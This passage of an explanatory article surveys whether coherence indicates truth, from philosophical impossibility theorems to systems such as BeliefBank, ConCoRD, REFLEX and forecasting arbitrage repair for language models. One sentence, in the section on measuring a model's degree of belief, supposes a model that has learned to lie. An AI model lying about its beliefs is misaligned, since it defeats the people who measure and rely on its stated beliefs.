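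Klein and Warfield's calculation also leaves out the evidence that usually leads people to hold their beliefs. Suppose independent witnesses, each right 90% of the time, reported each statement about Tweety. After the first two reports, the probability that both statements are true is 0.27. After the third, the probability that all three are true is 0.70, so the larger set is both more coherent and more likely to be true. Bovens and Olsson made this reply in 2002, using a different example.

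Merricks (1995), in *On Behalf of the Coherentist*, objects to judging sets of beliefs as a whole. He argues that we want true beliefs, and that someone who only wanted to avoid false ones could do so by believing almost nothing. He instead asks whether each belief becomes more likely to be true. In the zoo example, the third report raises the probability that Tweety is a bird from 0.47 to 0.80, and the probability that Tweety cannot fly from 0.80 to 0.93.

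Both replies work here because the third belief had its own report. If nobody has mentioned a penguin and an agent adds the belief only because it would explain the other two, the probability that all three are true is 0.20, lower than the 0.27 for the original pair. Klein and Warfield's warning therefore still applies to a system that invents explanations to make its notes agree.

### The impossibility results

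Two theorems show that a more coherent set of reports is not always more likely to be true, even when the sources are independent and partly reliable and other things are equal. This rules out a more modest claim that a coherentist could otherwise fall back on.

Bovens and Hartmann (2006), in *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings*, consider several sources that each report one statement. The sources are independent and equally reliable. Let x be a source's chance of asserting its statement if it is false, divided by its chance of asserting it if it is true. A witness who is right two-thirds of the time has an x of 0.5, and one who is right about 91% of the time has an x of 0.1. For three reports, Bayes's theorem gives:

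probability that all three are true = a₀ / (a₀ + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³)

Here a₀ is the probability, before any reports, that none of the statements is false, a₁ is the probability that exactly one is false, and so on. The table applies the formula to two sets of three statements.

| | None false | One false | Two false | Three false | All true, given reports with x = 0.1 | All true, given reports with x = 0.5 |
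|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First set** | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.17 |
| **Second set** | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.15 |

The second set is more likely to be true with the better witnesses, and the first set is more likely to be true with the worse ones. Good witnesses rarely make two mistakes at once, so the second set's large probability of two falsehoods hardly matters with them, but it matters a great deal with poor witnesses. A measure of coherence based only on the probabilities of the statements doesn't depend on the witnesses' reliability, so it ranks the two sets the same way in both columns and is wrong in one of them.

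The theorem thus shows that four conditions cannot all hold: coherence belongs to whole sets of statements, it depends only on the statements' probabilities, it can rank any two sets, and the more coherent set is more likely to be true when other things are equal. The things held equal include the reliability of the sources and the prior probability that all the statements are true, which is 0.05 in both rows. For pairs of statements, the conditions no longer conflict once both are fixed.

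Bovens and Hartmann would give up the third condition. In their book, they compare how much a set of reports raises confidence in its content with how much fully agreeing reports of the same content would raise it. One set counts as at least as coherent as another only if it scores at least as well at every level of reliability. By this test, reports from two witnesses who point to the same house in Tokyo are more coherent than reports from two who point to large, partly overlapping areas. Some pairs of sets, however, cannot be ranked.

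Olsson's 2005 theorem requires only two witnesses who say the same thing and whose reliability is uncertain. Suppose each witness either knows who committed a crime or picks a suspect at random. If each has a 50% chance of knowing, two who name the same person are right with probability 0.93 when there are ten suspects and 0.90 when there are two. If each has only a 10% chance of knowing, the probabilities are 0.33 and 0.60. Shogenji's measure rates the witnesses' agreement as more coherent when there are ten suspects, which gives the wrong order if each witness has a 10% chance of knowing. A measure that rated it as less coherent would give the wrong order if each had a 50% chance.

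The only way to avoid this problem is to score all such agreements equally, as the measure based on overlap does, but that measure has another problem. Olsson compares two groups of people reporting on the roll of a die. In the first, two people both report a one. In the second, ninety-nine people report a one and one more reports "one or two". The second group's reports have an overlap of only 0.5, against 1 for the first, but they are far more convincing.

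### What the theorems leave standing

The two theorems show that more coherence does not always mean higher probability. They don't affect the calculation in which two witnesses' agreement raised the probability from 0.70 to 0.84, and weaker claims about coherence can still be true. The philosopher Staffan Angere found in simulations that, by almost all the established measures of coherence, the more coherent set is usually the more probable one. William Roche proved that learning that a set is coherent raises the probability of each statement in it, though perhaps only slightly.

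Other critics think the theorems should hold more conditions fixed. For instance, Olsson lets the prior probability of the claim vary, as when the number of suspects changes from ten to two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this perhaps the most promising way to challenge the theorems, but warns that fixing enough conditions will make coherence lead to truth by definition.

Even where coherence helps, it can't show how likely a story is to be true. When two witnesses agree, the probability that their story is true is 0.60 if each is right 55% of the time and 0.99 if each is right 90% of the time, even though they agree equally in both cases. Lewis believed that we need to know only that our memories have some initial credibility, not how much, but Olsson shows that he was wrong.

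A more modest use of coherence is to flag possible errors, since a new report that clashes with everything else is a reason to check again. Trpin and Justin simulated agents that treat a drop in coherence as a sign of a problem with their evidence. This tended to make the agents' beliefs more accurate when the evidence was noisy, but misled them when it was systematically biased. A random mistake usually clashes with the other evidence, but if most of the evidence is biased in one direction, the accurate report clashes instead.

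### Whether coherence norms apply to language models

A person with contradictory beliefs is irrational, but standards of rationality don't apply to a toaster. In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) ask whether they apply to language models. They assume for the sake of argument that a model's internal states can represent the world, and ask whether rationality requires those states to be coherent.

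They argue that fitting together does not make a pretrained model's beliefs likely to be true, because the model has learned only to predict how text continues. Its task is to match its training text, and that text contradicts itself. If half the documents on a subject support one answer and half support the opposite, a model that gives each answer half the time matches the text well. People differ because their beliefs aim to describe a world that contains no contradictions. This also matters for methods that use a pretrained model's own probabilities to judge which answers fit together, since those probabilities come from the same text.

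Developers usually train a model further, and Hofweber and colleagues think this can change the answer. If people rate the model's responses and reward true ones, its internal states acquire the function of being true, and contradictory states fail at it. Giving the model a camera or training it on text chosen for accuracy could have the same effect. Once truth is the aim, the accuracy argument for coherent probabilities applies to the model as it does to a person. But Hofweber and colleagues concede that human raters reward what they believe to be true. A popular misconception could therefore survive both stages of training, and the model's related answers could all agree with it.

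The researchers also define how strongly a model believes a claim. They ask the model whether the claim is true, add up the probabilities of all the ways of saying yes, and divide by the total for yes and no. If a model gives 0.6 to yes, 0.2 to no and the rest to evasive replies, its degree of belief is 0.75. The definition doesn't force the degrees of belief in a claim and its negation to add up to 1, so it can reveal incoherence. The method would fail for a model that had learned to lie.

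An inconsistent answer is still hard to interpret, because the model may have fallen short of the coherence its later training requires, or it may have accurately learned inconsistent text. To distinguish these explanations, some of the same researchers trained a new model on partly artificial text in which they controlled the contradictions. The model's probabilities appeared to track how incoherent the text was. The researchers take this largely as a sign that rational norms have some effect, though a model that had only learned its text would show the same pattern. Existing methods for changing a model's beliefs fell far short of ideal updating on new evidence.

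### Initial reliability and independence

Agreement between an agent's answers is evidence of truth only if each answer has some initial reliability and the answers are partly independent. This means that the agent must be more likely to give each answer when it is true than when it is false, and the answers must not share all their mistakes.

Frequent agreement alone doesn't show that two sources aren't independent. Two independent witnesses who are each right 70% of the time will agree on 58% of yes-or-no questions, more than the 50% expected if they were guessing, because both are responding to the same facts. A better test is how often they are both wrong on questions with known answers. These two witnesses would both be wrong 9% of the time, but if one simply copied the other, they would both be wrong 30% of the time.

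Separate runs of an agent can make correlated errors even if they exchange no information. Suppose an agent is right 95% of the time on the easy half of a set of yes-or-no questions and 45% of the time on the hard half, which averages 70%. Two runs will both be wrong on about 15% of the questions, because both are less accurate on the same half. When they agree, the probability that they are right is about 0.78, compared with 0.84 if their errors were independent. On the hard half alone, agreement lowers the probability of being right from 0.45 to 0.40. Using different models or programs may reduce the overlap in errors, but only if they are less accurate on different questions.

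## Repairing a store of beliefs with a constraint solver

Programs that keep stored beliefs consistent are much older than language models. *Truth Maintenance Systems for Problem Solving* (Doyle, 1977) described a program that records the justification for each belief. Suppose the agent planning the Lisbon trip concludes that the traveller needs a taxi, because the flight lands at 00:20 and the last train leaves at midnight. If the flight moves to 21:00, a truth maintenance system drops the conclusion about the taxi but keeps the hotel booking, which didn't depend on the landing time. When the system finds a contradiction, it traces the conflicting beliefs back to their underlying assumptions and reconsiders one of them. This is much faster than undoing its latest steps one by one.

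Johan de Kleer's 1986 system labels each belief with the sets of assumptions that support it. According to the survey *From Doyle to AGM* (2026), this lets a program reason in several contexts at once, such as one with a morning flight and one with an evening flight. McAllester's *Truth Maintenance* (1990) describes Doyle's system as an independent module that maintains beliefs for other programs. Those programs supply the justifications, and a bad justification can preserve a false belief. Doyle (1983) called "reason maintenance" a less deceptive name than "truth maintenance", and it fits better because the system checks whether a belief still has a reason behind it, not whether it is true.

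### How BeliefBank chooses what to change

A language model doesn't record justifications for its answers, and it is more confident in some than in others. *BeliefBank* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that asks a model yes-or-no questions about animals and plants. It stores each answer as a sentence, a label of true or false, and a weight between 0 and 1 based on the model's confidence. It also keeps a separate list of weighted constraints. If the constraint "a dog has a tail" has a weight of 0.8, the system incurs a penalty of 0.8 for storing both that a poodle is a dog and that it has no tail.

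Deciding which answers to change is a weighted MaxSAT problem, short for "maximum satisfiability". A satisfiability problem asks whether some combination of true and false labels meets every condition on a list. If none does, a MaxSAT solver finds the combination that breaks the least weight. In BeliefBank, the model's answers count as conditions alongside the constraints, and the solver minimizes this sum:

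total penalty = λ × (weights of the answers it changes) + (weights of the constraints it breaks)

A higher λ makes the solver less likely to change the model's answers. Kassner and colleagues set it using labelled facts that they kept out of the test.

The paper describes one repair that went right and one that went wrong. The simplified versions below use three beliefs each, with invented weights and λ set to 1. In the first, the model answered that a pine is a plant (0.8), a tree (0.9) and a vertebrate (0.9). The constraints are that every tree is a plant (1.0) and that nothing is both a plant and a vertebrate (1.0). In the second, the model answered that a rat is not a cat (0.9), has a tail (0.9) and catches mice (0.9). The constraints, both weak, are that things with tails are cats (0.5) and that things that catch mice are cats (0.5).

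| Answers the solver could change | Penalty for changed answers | Penalty for broken constraints | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pine:** none | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| **Pine:** "is a vertebrate" | 0.9 | 0 | **0.9** |
| **Pine:** "is a plant" | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| **Pine:** "is a plant" and "is a tree" | 1.7 | 0 | 1.7 |
| **Rat:** none | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| **Rat:** "is not a cat" | 0.9 | 0 | **0.9** |
| **Rat:** "has a tail" | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.4 |
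| **Rat:** "has a tail" and "catches mice" | 1.8 | 0 | 1.8 |

The solver correctly rejects "a pine is a vertebrate", although the model gave that statement higher confidence than "a pine is a plant". Without the belief that a pine is a tree, the solver would have kept "vertebrate" and dropped "plant", for a penalty of 0.8.

In the second case, the solver wrongly labels a rat as a cat. One weak constraint would not overturn the model's correct answer, since 0.5 is less than 0.9, but two do, since they add up to 1.0. The real constraints of this kind were looser, such as "if X has a tail, X is a dog or a cat or …", and the researchers included them so that the solver couldn't satisfy every constraint by labelling every sentence false. In the real system, several of them together also outweighed a strong constraint that a rat is not a feline. The solver adds up penalties as if each constraint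 were separate evidence, so overlapping constraints can count the same evidence more than once.

BeliefBank's other mechanism, feedback, shows the model three stored beliefs along with each new question. The model wrongly answered yes when asked whether a swallow has gills, but it answered no when the question came with the stored belief that a swallow is not a fish. The system picks the three beliefs either at random from those about the same animal or plant, or by choosing those that a yes or a no would contradict most strongly. Feedback can also spread mistakes. An early wrong answer, "a poodle is not a mammal", led the model to change its correct answer that a poodle is a dog.

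### What happened to accuracy

Kassner and colleagues gathered 2,612 constraints from ConceptNet and WordNet, two public databases of general knowledge and word meanings. Of these, 1,836 were implications and 776 were mutual exclusions, such as "a bird is not a fish". They tested the system on 12,525 labelled sentences about 85 animals and plants, presented in ten batches. For the language model, they used Macaw without further training. Its developers had trained it on about 400,000 questions and answers.

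Because most of the test sentences were false, a system could get high accuracy by calling every sentence false. The researchers therefore used the F1 score, which combines the share of "true" answers that are correct with the share of true sentences that the system finds. Consistency is the share of applicable constraints that the stored beliefs satisfy. The table gives F1 and consistency as percentages after the last batch.

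| Configuration | Accuracy (F1) | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 69.3 | 72.5 |
| Feedback with random beliefs on the same topic | 77.8 | 72.3 |
| Feedback with the most relevant beliefs | 79.5 | 81.0 |
| Constraint solver | 85.8 | 96.0 |
| Constraint solver and relevant feedback | 86.6 | 97.0 |

The high consistency with the solver is unsurprising, since the measure uses the same constraints that the solver enforces. The gain of 16.5 points in F1 is more interesting. Accuracy and consistency did not always rise together. Feeding randomly chosen beliefs back to the model raised F1 by 8.5 points but did not change consistency. When the most relevant beliefs were chosen instead, consistency rose by almost 9 points and F1 by only 1.7. Kassner and colleagues speculate that feedback may help by focusing the model on important facts or by settling the meaning of an ambiguous word such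 as "swallow".

### How much of the gain came from outside knowledge

People supplied BeliefBank's constraints, and the researchers tuned the constraint weights to maximize F1 on 1,072 labelled facts about seven entities. The solver therefore had a good deal of information that did not come from the model's answers.

The reference labels were not independent of the constraints either. People labelled only the facts that no other fact in the set implied, and the researchers derived the remaining labels from the same implications and exclusions that the solver later enforced. If a person marked "a poodle is a dog" as true, the label for "a poodle has a tail" followed from the rule that dogs have tails. The researchers call these labels "silver" because the implications do not hold for every entity. If one rule were that birds can fly, for example, a penguin's label would be wrong, and the solver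 would be marked correct for making the same mistake.

The constraints also suited Macaw's weakness, which was answering yes too often. It answered yes to about 98% of the true sentences, but only about 54% of its yes answers were right. For instance, it answered yes when asked whether a poodle is a bathroom. Exclusion rules help by turning surplus yes answers into no answers. A simpler remedy would be to count a yes only when the model's confidence exceeds a high threshold, set on the same 1,072 facts. Kassner and colleagues didn't test this, so it is unclear how much of the gain required a solver.

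In another test, a person corrected every wrong belief after the first batch, six on average. This raised final F1 and consistency by 2 points each, beyond the direct effect of the corrected beliefs. BeliefBank looks like an efficient way to spread knowledge that people have put in. A few thousand general rules can correct answers about many animals, which is valuable if the rules are available. But BeliefBank is weak evidence that a model can correct itself just by making its own beliefs agree. Random feedback, which comes closest to using only the model's own beliefs, improved accuracy but not consistency.

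*Towards Logically Consistent Language Models via Probabilistic Reasoning* (2024) trains BeliefBank's constraints into the model instead of applying them afterwards. It reports high accuracy and consistency, but it measures them on the same silver labels.

### Constraints from an entailment model

Writing constraints by hand is slow, and most subjects have no ready-made list. *Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference* (Mitchell, Noh and colleagues, 2022) introduces ConCoRD, a system that gets its constraints from a second model. This entailment model predicts whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither.

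In one of their examples, the answering model's first choice for the capital of both Afghanistan and Georgia is Tbilisi. Suppose it gives Tbilisi 0.55 and Kabul 0.45 for Afghanistan, and Tbilisi 0.9 and Atlanta 0.1 for Georgia. The entailment model assigns a probability of 0.9 to a contradiction between the two Tbilisi answers. ConCoRD multiplies together the odds of the answers it selects, then multiplies by 1 − 0.9 if it selects both contradictory ones:

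- Tbilisi for both: (0.55/0.45) × (0.9/0.1) × 0.1 = 1.1
- Kabul and Tbilisi: (0.45/0.55) × (0.9/0.1) ≈ 7.4

The second combination scores higher, so ConCoRD changes the first answer to Kabul. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum of penalties, which lets a MaxSAT solver search for the best combination.

On the BeliefBank questions, ConCoRD raised the F1 of the same size of Macaw from 0.831 to 0.914. The hand-made constraints raised it only to 0.862, though with slightly higher consistency (0.934 against 0.920). If the silver labels had only reproduced the hand-made rules, those rules should have raised F1 more than ConCoRD did, so shared labels may not explain all of BeliefBank's gain. The two studies' figures aren't directly comparable, because Macaw started at 0.831 in this study and 0.693 in the earlier one, and the numbers of facts and constraints differ. ConCoRD's entailment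 model also adds outside knowledge, because it learned from sentence pairs labelled by people.

A test using questions about photographs gave better evidence, because the reference answers did not come from the constraints and people had checked the test set. The questions came in related groups, such as what colour a horse is and whether it is brown. On 6,751 questions, ConCoRD raised accuracy from 65.6% to 70.6% for one model and from 78.4% to 80.4% for another. Always choosing the right answer when it was among the model's top two would have given 82.4% and 88.2%, so ConCoRD achieved about 30% and 20% of the possible improvement.

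The method still needed labelled questions to set how much to trust each model, and no single entailment model was best on every task. The researchers found that a belief with many consequences was too easy to overturn, because each misjudged consequence counted against it. They added a reward for implications in which both statements are true, and this consistently improved results.

### Constraints from the model itself

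*Language Models with Rationality* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2023) describes REFLEX, a system that needs less outside help because it prompts the model for the rules as well as the answers. In one example, the model answers that giraffes give live birth and, with more confidence, that spiders do too. REFLEX prompts the model for reasons for each answer, then for reasons for those reasons, and checks each one by asking the model whether it is true and whether the inference holds. It also adds the negation of each statement. A MaxSAT solver then makes the resulting network, which averages more than 350 statements per question, as consistent as possible. In the example, the solver rejects the answer about spiders.

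The researchers used existing multiple-choice tests, so the right answers did not depend on REFLEX's rules. The model was Entailer, an 11-billion-parameter system built to explain its answers.

| Question set | Consistency, model alone | Consistency, REFLEX | Accuracy, model alone | Accuracy, REFLEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EntailmentBank | 87.0% | 96.1% | 79.4% | 79.9% |
| OBQA | 88.2% | 95.9% | 74.0% | 75.0% |
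| QuaRTz | 85.7% | 96.6% | 80.2% | 80.0% |

Consistency rose by 8 to 11 points, but accuracy barely changed. The solver corrected some wrong answers but made nearly as many right answers wrong, so the net gain across all three sets was about five questions out of 1,623.

Kassner and colleagues examined 50 questions that REFLEX got wrong. In about 30%, the model never produced a rule needed to support the right answer. For example, the system chose a lung over the liver as the organ a person cannot live without, because it had no rule that a person can live with one lung. In about another 30%, the model held false beliefs too strongly for the solver to overturn. The model assigned high confidence to the beliefs that river deltas are reservoirs and that reservoirs always provide fresh water, and the solver used them to reverse the model's correct answer about deltas. Bad rules, such as one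 inferring that spiders use trickery because some animals do, caused about 10% of the errors.

In REFLEX, the same model answers the question, gives the reasons and checks them, so a mistake can easily pass every stage. BeliefBank's solver gained 16.5 points with hand-made rules, ConCoRD gained between 2 and 8 with an entailment model, and REFLEX gained almost nothing with rules its own model wrote. The comparison is rough because the models and questions also varied, but it suggests that most of the improvement came from knowledge added from outside the model. REFLEX is still useful because a reader can inspect the beliefs that led to an answer and find the false one.

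### Coherence as a maximum cut

The philosopher Paul Thagard treats coherence itself as a constraint problem. In his account, some pairs of statements fit together and others conflict, and the task is to divide all the statements into accepted and rejected ones. A pair that fits together should end up on the same side, and a pair that conflicts should be split. Computer scientists call this approach coherence-driven inference. They draw the statements as points in a graph, with a positive weight on each link between statements that fit and a negative weight on each link between statements that conflict. The coherence of a division is then:

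coherence = −(sum of the weights on links between accepted and rejected statements)

Suppose statements a and b fit together (+1), and c conflicts with both (−1 each). Accepting a and b and rejecting c cuts the two negative links, so the coherence is 2. Accepting a and c and rejecting b cuts one positive link and one negative link, so the coherence is 0. Finding the division with the highest coherence is a standard problem called maximum cut. It becomes hard as the graph grows, but 23 statements have only about 4.2 million divisions, and a computer can check them all.

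Researchers almost always built these graphs by hand until language models could do it. *Neurosymbolic artificial intelligence via large language models and coherence-driven inference* (Huntsman and Thomas, 2025) tested how well models do this. The researchers generated 76 graphs of 5 to 23 statements and wrote artificial sentences to match, such as "the living room is hot" and "the living room is cold and the kitchen is cold". They asked models to recover the links from the sentences. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 0.90 out of 1 on graphs with few links and 0.69 on graphs with many, while a smaller model, Phi-4, scored around 0.4 on both.

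These scores measure how well the models reconstruct the graph, not whether the statements that the method accepts are true. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may make fewer mistakes. But even with a perfect graph, the method would face the old objection to coherentism in its simplest form, because swapping the accepted and rejected statements never changes the score. Rejecting a and b and accepting c, for example, also has a coherence of 2, so the graph can't show which side to believe.

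Thagard's usual remedy is to give priority to observations. Huntsman (2025), in *Automatic coherence-driven inference on arguments*, applies it to six statements about ending the war in Ukraine, which he took from a White House meeting in February 2025. Of the 32 ways to divide the statements into two groups, the most coherent put three in each. Huntsman accepted the group containing the one statement he considered an established fact, including the other two statements in it. If a case has no such fact, he leaves the choice to a person.

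He also applies the method to an ancient Greek dialogue, a courtroom play and a school segregation case, but does not measure accuracy on any of them. In the later examples, he has a model build each graph many times and takes the median weight for each link. This reduces errors in the ratings that vary between runs, but not errors the model makes consistently.

### Links between an agent's memories

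*Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025) found that even leading models still contradicted themselves about simple relations, such as which of two events came first. More recent systems often avoid BeliefBank's difficulty by starting from constraints that the task supplies. *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives a model a file of facts and rules, asks several related questions, and repairs answers that cannot all be true. It reports that the answers were more consistent as a set.

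In *Reliable Reasoning with Large Language Models via Preference-Based Maximum Satisfiability* (2026), a model translates a user's requirements into code, and a MaxSAT solver finds the best solution. For the Lisbon trip, the €800 limit would be a constraint that no booking may break, and the solver would satisfy a preference for morning flights if it could. Here the task is to satisfy the constraints, so a consistent solution is correct as long as the model has translated the request faithfully.

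Some systems are also using truth maintenance again, to keep an agent's long-term memory up to date. They differ mainly in where the links between memories come from. *PACMI* (2026) tests its method with links annotated by people and leaves finding them in raw text to future work. The system in *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (2026) uses a model to extract the justifications from the conversation.

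Given the correct links, the system in *Grounded Continuation* (2026) found every belief that a change affected, directly or indirectly. It also answered questions better than a system that only retrieves relevant text, on two benchmarks and with five models. But a model that has to find the links itself will sometimes get them wrong, and *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (2026) warns that this can cause missed or unnecessary revisions. If nothing in the agent's memory connects the taxi to the landing time, the taxi will stay booked for the old time after the flight moves to 21:00.

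## Making probability forecasts obey the rules of probability

Most of the gain from repairing stored beliefs seemed to come from rules that people or a second model supplied. For forecasts, many of the rules don't have to be supplied, because the rules of probability apply to every subject. These rules can also expose errors before the outcome is known. Nobody can score a prediction about 2028 until 2028, but a forecaster who gives each of two rival candidates a 60% chance of winning has made a mistake that is visible today, because the chances add up to more than 100%. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested whether more consistent forecasters are more accurate, and then whether making a forecaster more consistent improves its accuracy. The results were much more positive for the first question than for the second.

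### Ten checks and a trader's profit

The researchers ask a model several related questions separately and check whether its answers follow ten rules. The simplest, Negation, requires the probabilities of an event and its opposite to add up to 1. Another, Cond (for "conditional"), requires the probability of A, multiplied by the probability of B given A, to equal the probability of both. For example, if a model assigns a probability of 0.2 to an airline strike and 0.5 to a flight being cancelled if there is a strike, it should assign 0.1 to both happening.

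To compare violations of different rules, Paleka and colleagues convert them all into money. They treat the forecasts as prices set by an automated market maker, which pays traders for improving its prices. A trader who moves the price of an event from p to r earns log r − log p if the event happens and log(1 − r) − log(1 − p) if it doesn't, and a negative result is a loss. If the prices are inconsistent, the trader can move them to a consistent set and profit in every outcome. The arbitrage metric is the largest profit that a trader can guarantee. For Negation, with a forecast of p for the event and q for its opposite, it is:

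profit = −2 log( √(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q) )

Suppose a forecaster gives a probability of 0.5 that an event will happen and 0.6 that it won't. A trader can make a guaranteed profit of −2 log(0.447 + 0.548), or about 0.01, by moving these prices to about 0.45 and 0.55. If the event happens, the trader loses 0.107 on the first price and gains 0.117 on the second. If it doesn't, the trader gains 0.096 on the first and loses 0.086 on the second.

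The researchers count any profit of 0.01 or more as a failed check. The same gap allows a larger profit when forecasts are near 0 or 1. Forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01 also miss a total of 1 by 0.1, but they allow a profit of about 0.057. In the strike example, a model that gave 0.2 instead of 0.1 to a strike that cancels the flight would allow a profit of about 0.02. The trader would move all three forecasts to about 0.24 for a strike, 0.60 for a cancellation if there is a strike, and 0.14 for a strike that cancels the flight.

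A second measure, the frequentist metric, allows for noise. It treats each forecast as an estimate from a limited number of samples and counts how many standard deviations the forecasts are from obeying the rule.

### Consistency as a sign of accuracy

Paleka and colleagues used 242 questions from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold, and 1,000 that a language model wrote from news articles. All resolved between May and August 2024, after the tested models' training data ended. For each rule, they built 200 sets of linked questions from the platform questions and 300 from the news questions. They tested eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, and had several of them forecast both with and without first writing out their reasoning. They left out forecasters with a Brier score worse than 0.25, the score for answering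 0.5 to every question.

The table shows the correlation between the arbitrage metric and the Brier score across forecasters. A positive correlation means that more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate.

| Check | What the probabilities must satisfy | Platform questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | A and "not A" add up to 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | Two wordings of A get the same probability | 0.57 | 0.13 |
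| Consequence | If A implies B, A is no more likely than B | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| AndOr | A plus B equals "A or B" plus "A and B" | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| And | "A and B" is no more likely than A or than B, and at least A plus B minus 1 | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Or | "A or B" is at least as likely as either, and no more than their sum | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| But | "A or B" equals A plus "B but not A" | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| Cond | A times "B given A" equals "A and B" | 0.92 | 0.71 |
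| CondCond | The same rule for three events | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| ExpEvidence | A equals the average of "A given B" and "A given not B", weighted by how likely B is | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All ten together | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The conditional checks predicted accuracy best, while AndOr, Or and ExpEvidence predicted it poorly. Negation predicted accuracy well on the platform questions, but on the news questions, forecasters that were more consistent on it tended to be less accurate. Some checks are uninformative partly because a forecaster can pass them without knowing anything. One that always answers 0.5 passes seven of the ten, failing only But, Cond and CondCond, the three checks with the highest correlations on the news questions.

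The individual figures are rough because there were so few forecasters. The researchers also accept that consistency and accuracy are correlated partly because better models do better on both. For comparison, they correlated the Brier scores with the models' error rates on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and got 0.55 on the platform questions and 0.38 on the news questions. The combined consistency score had a slightly stronger correlation with the Brier scores on both sets, and the frequentist version had a stronger one still, at 0.85 and 0.66.

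The pattern also appears among newer models. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked 15 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, for the probabilities of 14 linked events about a stock's next daily return. They repeated this for 100 combinations of stock and date. They measured incoherence as the profit a bettor could guarantee per dollar staked at fixed prices, so the figures aren't comparable with those above. Incoherence ranged from 0.002 for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2, while Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. The models' rankings on the two measures had a correlation of 0.91. Some models' training data may have included the outcomes, which would have made those models both more accurate and more coherent, but the narrow range of Brier scores suggests this effect was small.

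Greater accuracy may produce consistency. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which Chandak and colleagues trained a model on the actual outcomes of forecasting questions. The model's arbitrage violations fell even though the training did not reward consistency. If knowledge produces both accuracy and consistency, forcing a forecaster to be consistent won't necessarily give it that knowledge.

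### Repairing forecasts by arbitrage

To test this, Paleka and colleagues built ArbitrageForecaster, which uses the trader's calculation to change a model's forecasts. Suppose a user asks whether the fare to Lisbon will rise before Friday.

1. The system writes a linked question, such as whether the fare will *not* rise.
2. The base model answers each question separately, giving 0.9 and 0.4.
3. The system calculates the consistent prices that the trader would set, about 0.79 and 0.21, and returns 0.79 as the answer to the user's question.

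One round doesn't guarantee consistency, because each question is repaired against its own linked question. If a model gives 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 to three successive rewordings, repairing the first against the second gives about 0.55, and repairing the second against the third gives about 0.65, so the forecasts still differ. The researchers therefore also ran the system on its own outputs, for up to four rounds. With all ten checks, one round would take 49 model calls per question, and four rounds would cost about $2,500 per question, so they tried only Negation, Paraphrase and ExpEvidence, with GPT-4o mini as the base model. For ExpEvidence, they repeated the repair with new linked questions instead of nesting the rounds.

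The table gives the average violation, measured by arbitrage profit, and the Brier score on the news questions. Lower is better throughout.

| Repair | Negation | Paraphrase | Cond | All ten checks | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.036 | 0.013 | 0.062 | 0.030 | 0.185 |
| Negation, one round | 0.012 | 0.012 | 0.085 | 0.036 | 0.204 |
| Negation, four rounds | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.131 | 0.046 | 0.201 |
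| Paraphrase, four rounds | 0.024 | 0.002 | 0.071 | 0.026 | 0.175 |
| Negation and Paraphrase, four rounds | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.077 | 0.031 | 0.202 |
| ExpEvidence, four times | 0.025 | 0.005 | 0.040 | 0.017 | 0.173 |

Every repair reduced violations of the rule it enforced. Four rounds of Negation repair removed almost 90% of the Negation violations but more than doubled the Cond violations and made the forecasts less accurate. Results worsened on five of the nine checks that this repair did not target and improved on the other four.

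Paleka and colleagues conclude that repair did not reliably improve accuracy, or consistency on the checks it wasn't tuned for. That conclusion fits the Negation results but slightly understates the other two. Paraphrase repair lowered the Brier score by about 0.01 and reduced the average violation on eight of the nine other checks. ExpEvidence repair lowered the Brier score by slightly more and reduced the average violation on all nine. The tables give no margins of error, so these small gains in accuracy and some of the loss from Negation repair could be noise. Still, the results suggest that the choice of linked question matters.

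### Why a guaranteed gain can miss the question asked

The loss of accuracy is compatible with the theorem that every incoherent set of forecasts has a coherent replacement with lower error in every outcome, because the theorem covers the total error over all the linked questions and the user asked only one of them. For example, the repair that minimizes squared error changes forecasts of 0.9 for a fare rise and 0.4 for no rise to 0.75 and 0.25. This reduces the total error whether or not the fare rises. If it does rise, however, the error on the user's question increases from 0.01 to 0.0625, and only the forecast for the added question, which the user never sees, improves.

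*Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* (Kato, 2026) gives a more extreme example. A forecaster gives event A a probability of 1 whenever it is going to happen and 0 whenever it isn't, but always gives "not A" 0.5. When A is going to happen, the squared-error repair changes 1 and 0.5 to 0.75 and 0.25. This halves the total squared error but makes the perfect forecast for A worse. Kato also shows that incoherence can be used to prove a minimum average calibration error, meaning the gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies. In tests of four predictors on two datasets, these minimums ranged from 0.029 to 0.194. But without further assumptions, nobody can assign the error to a particular question.

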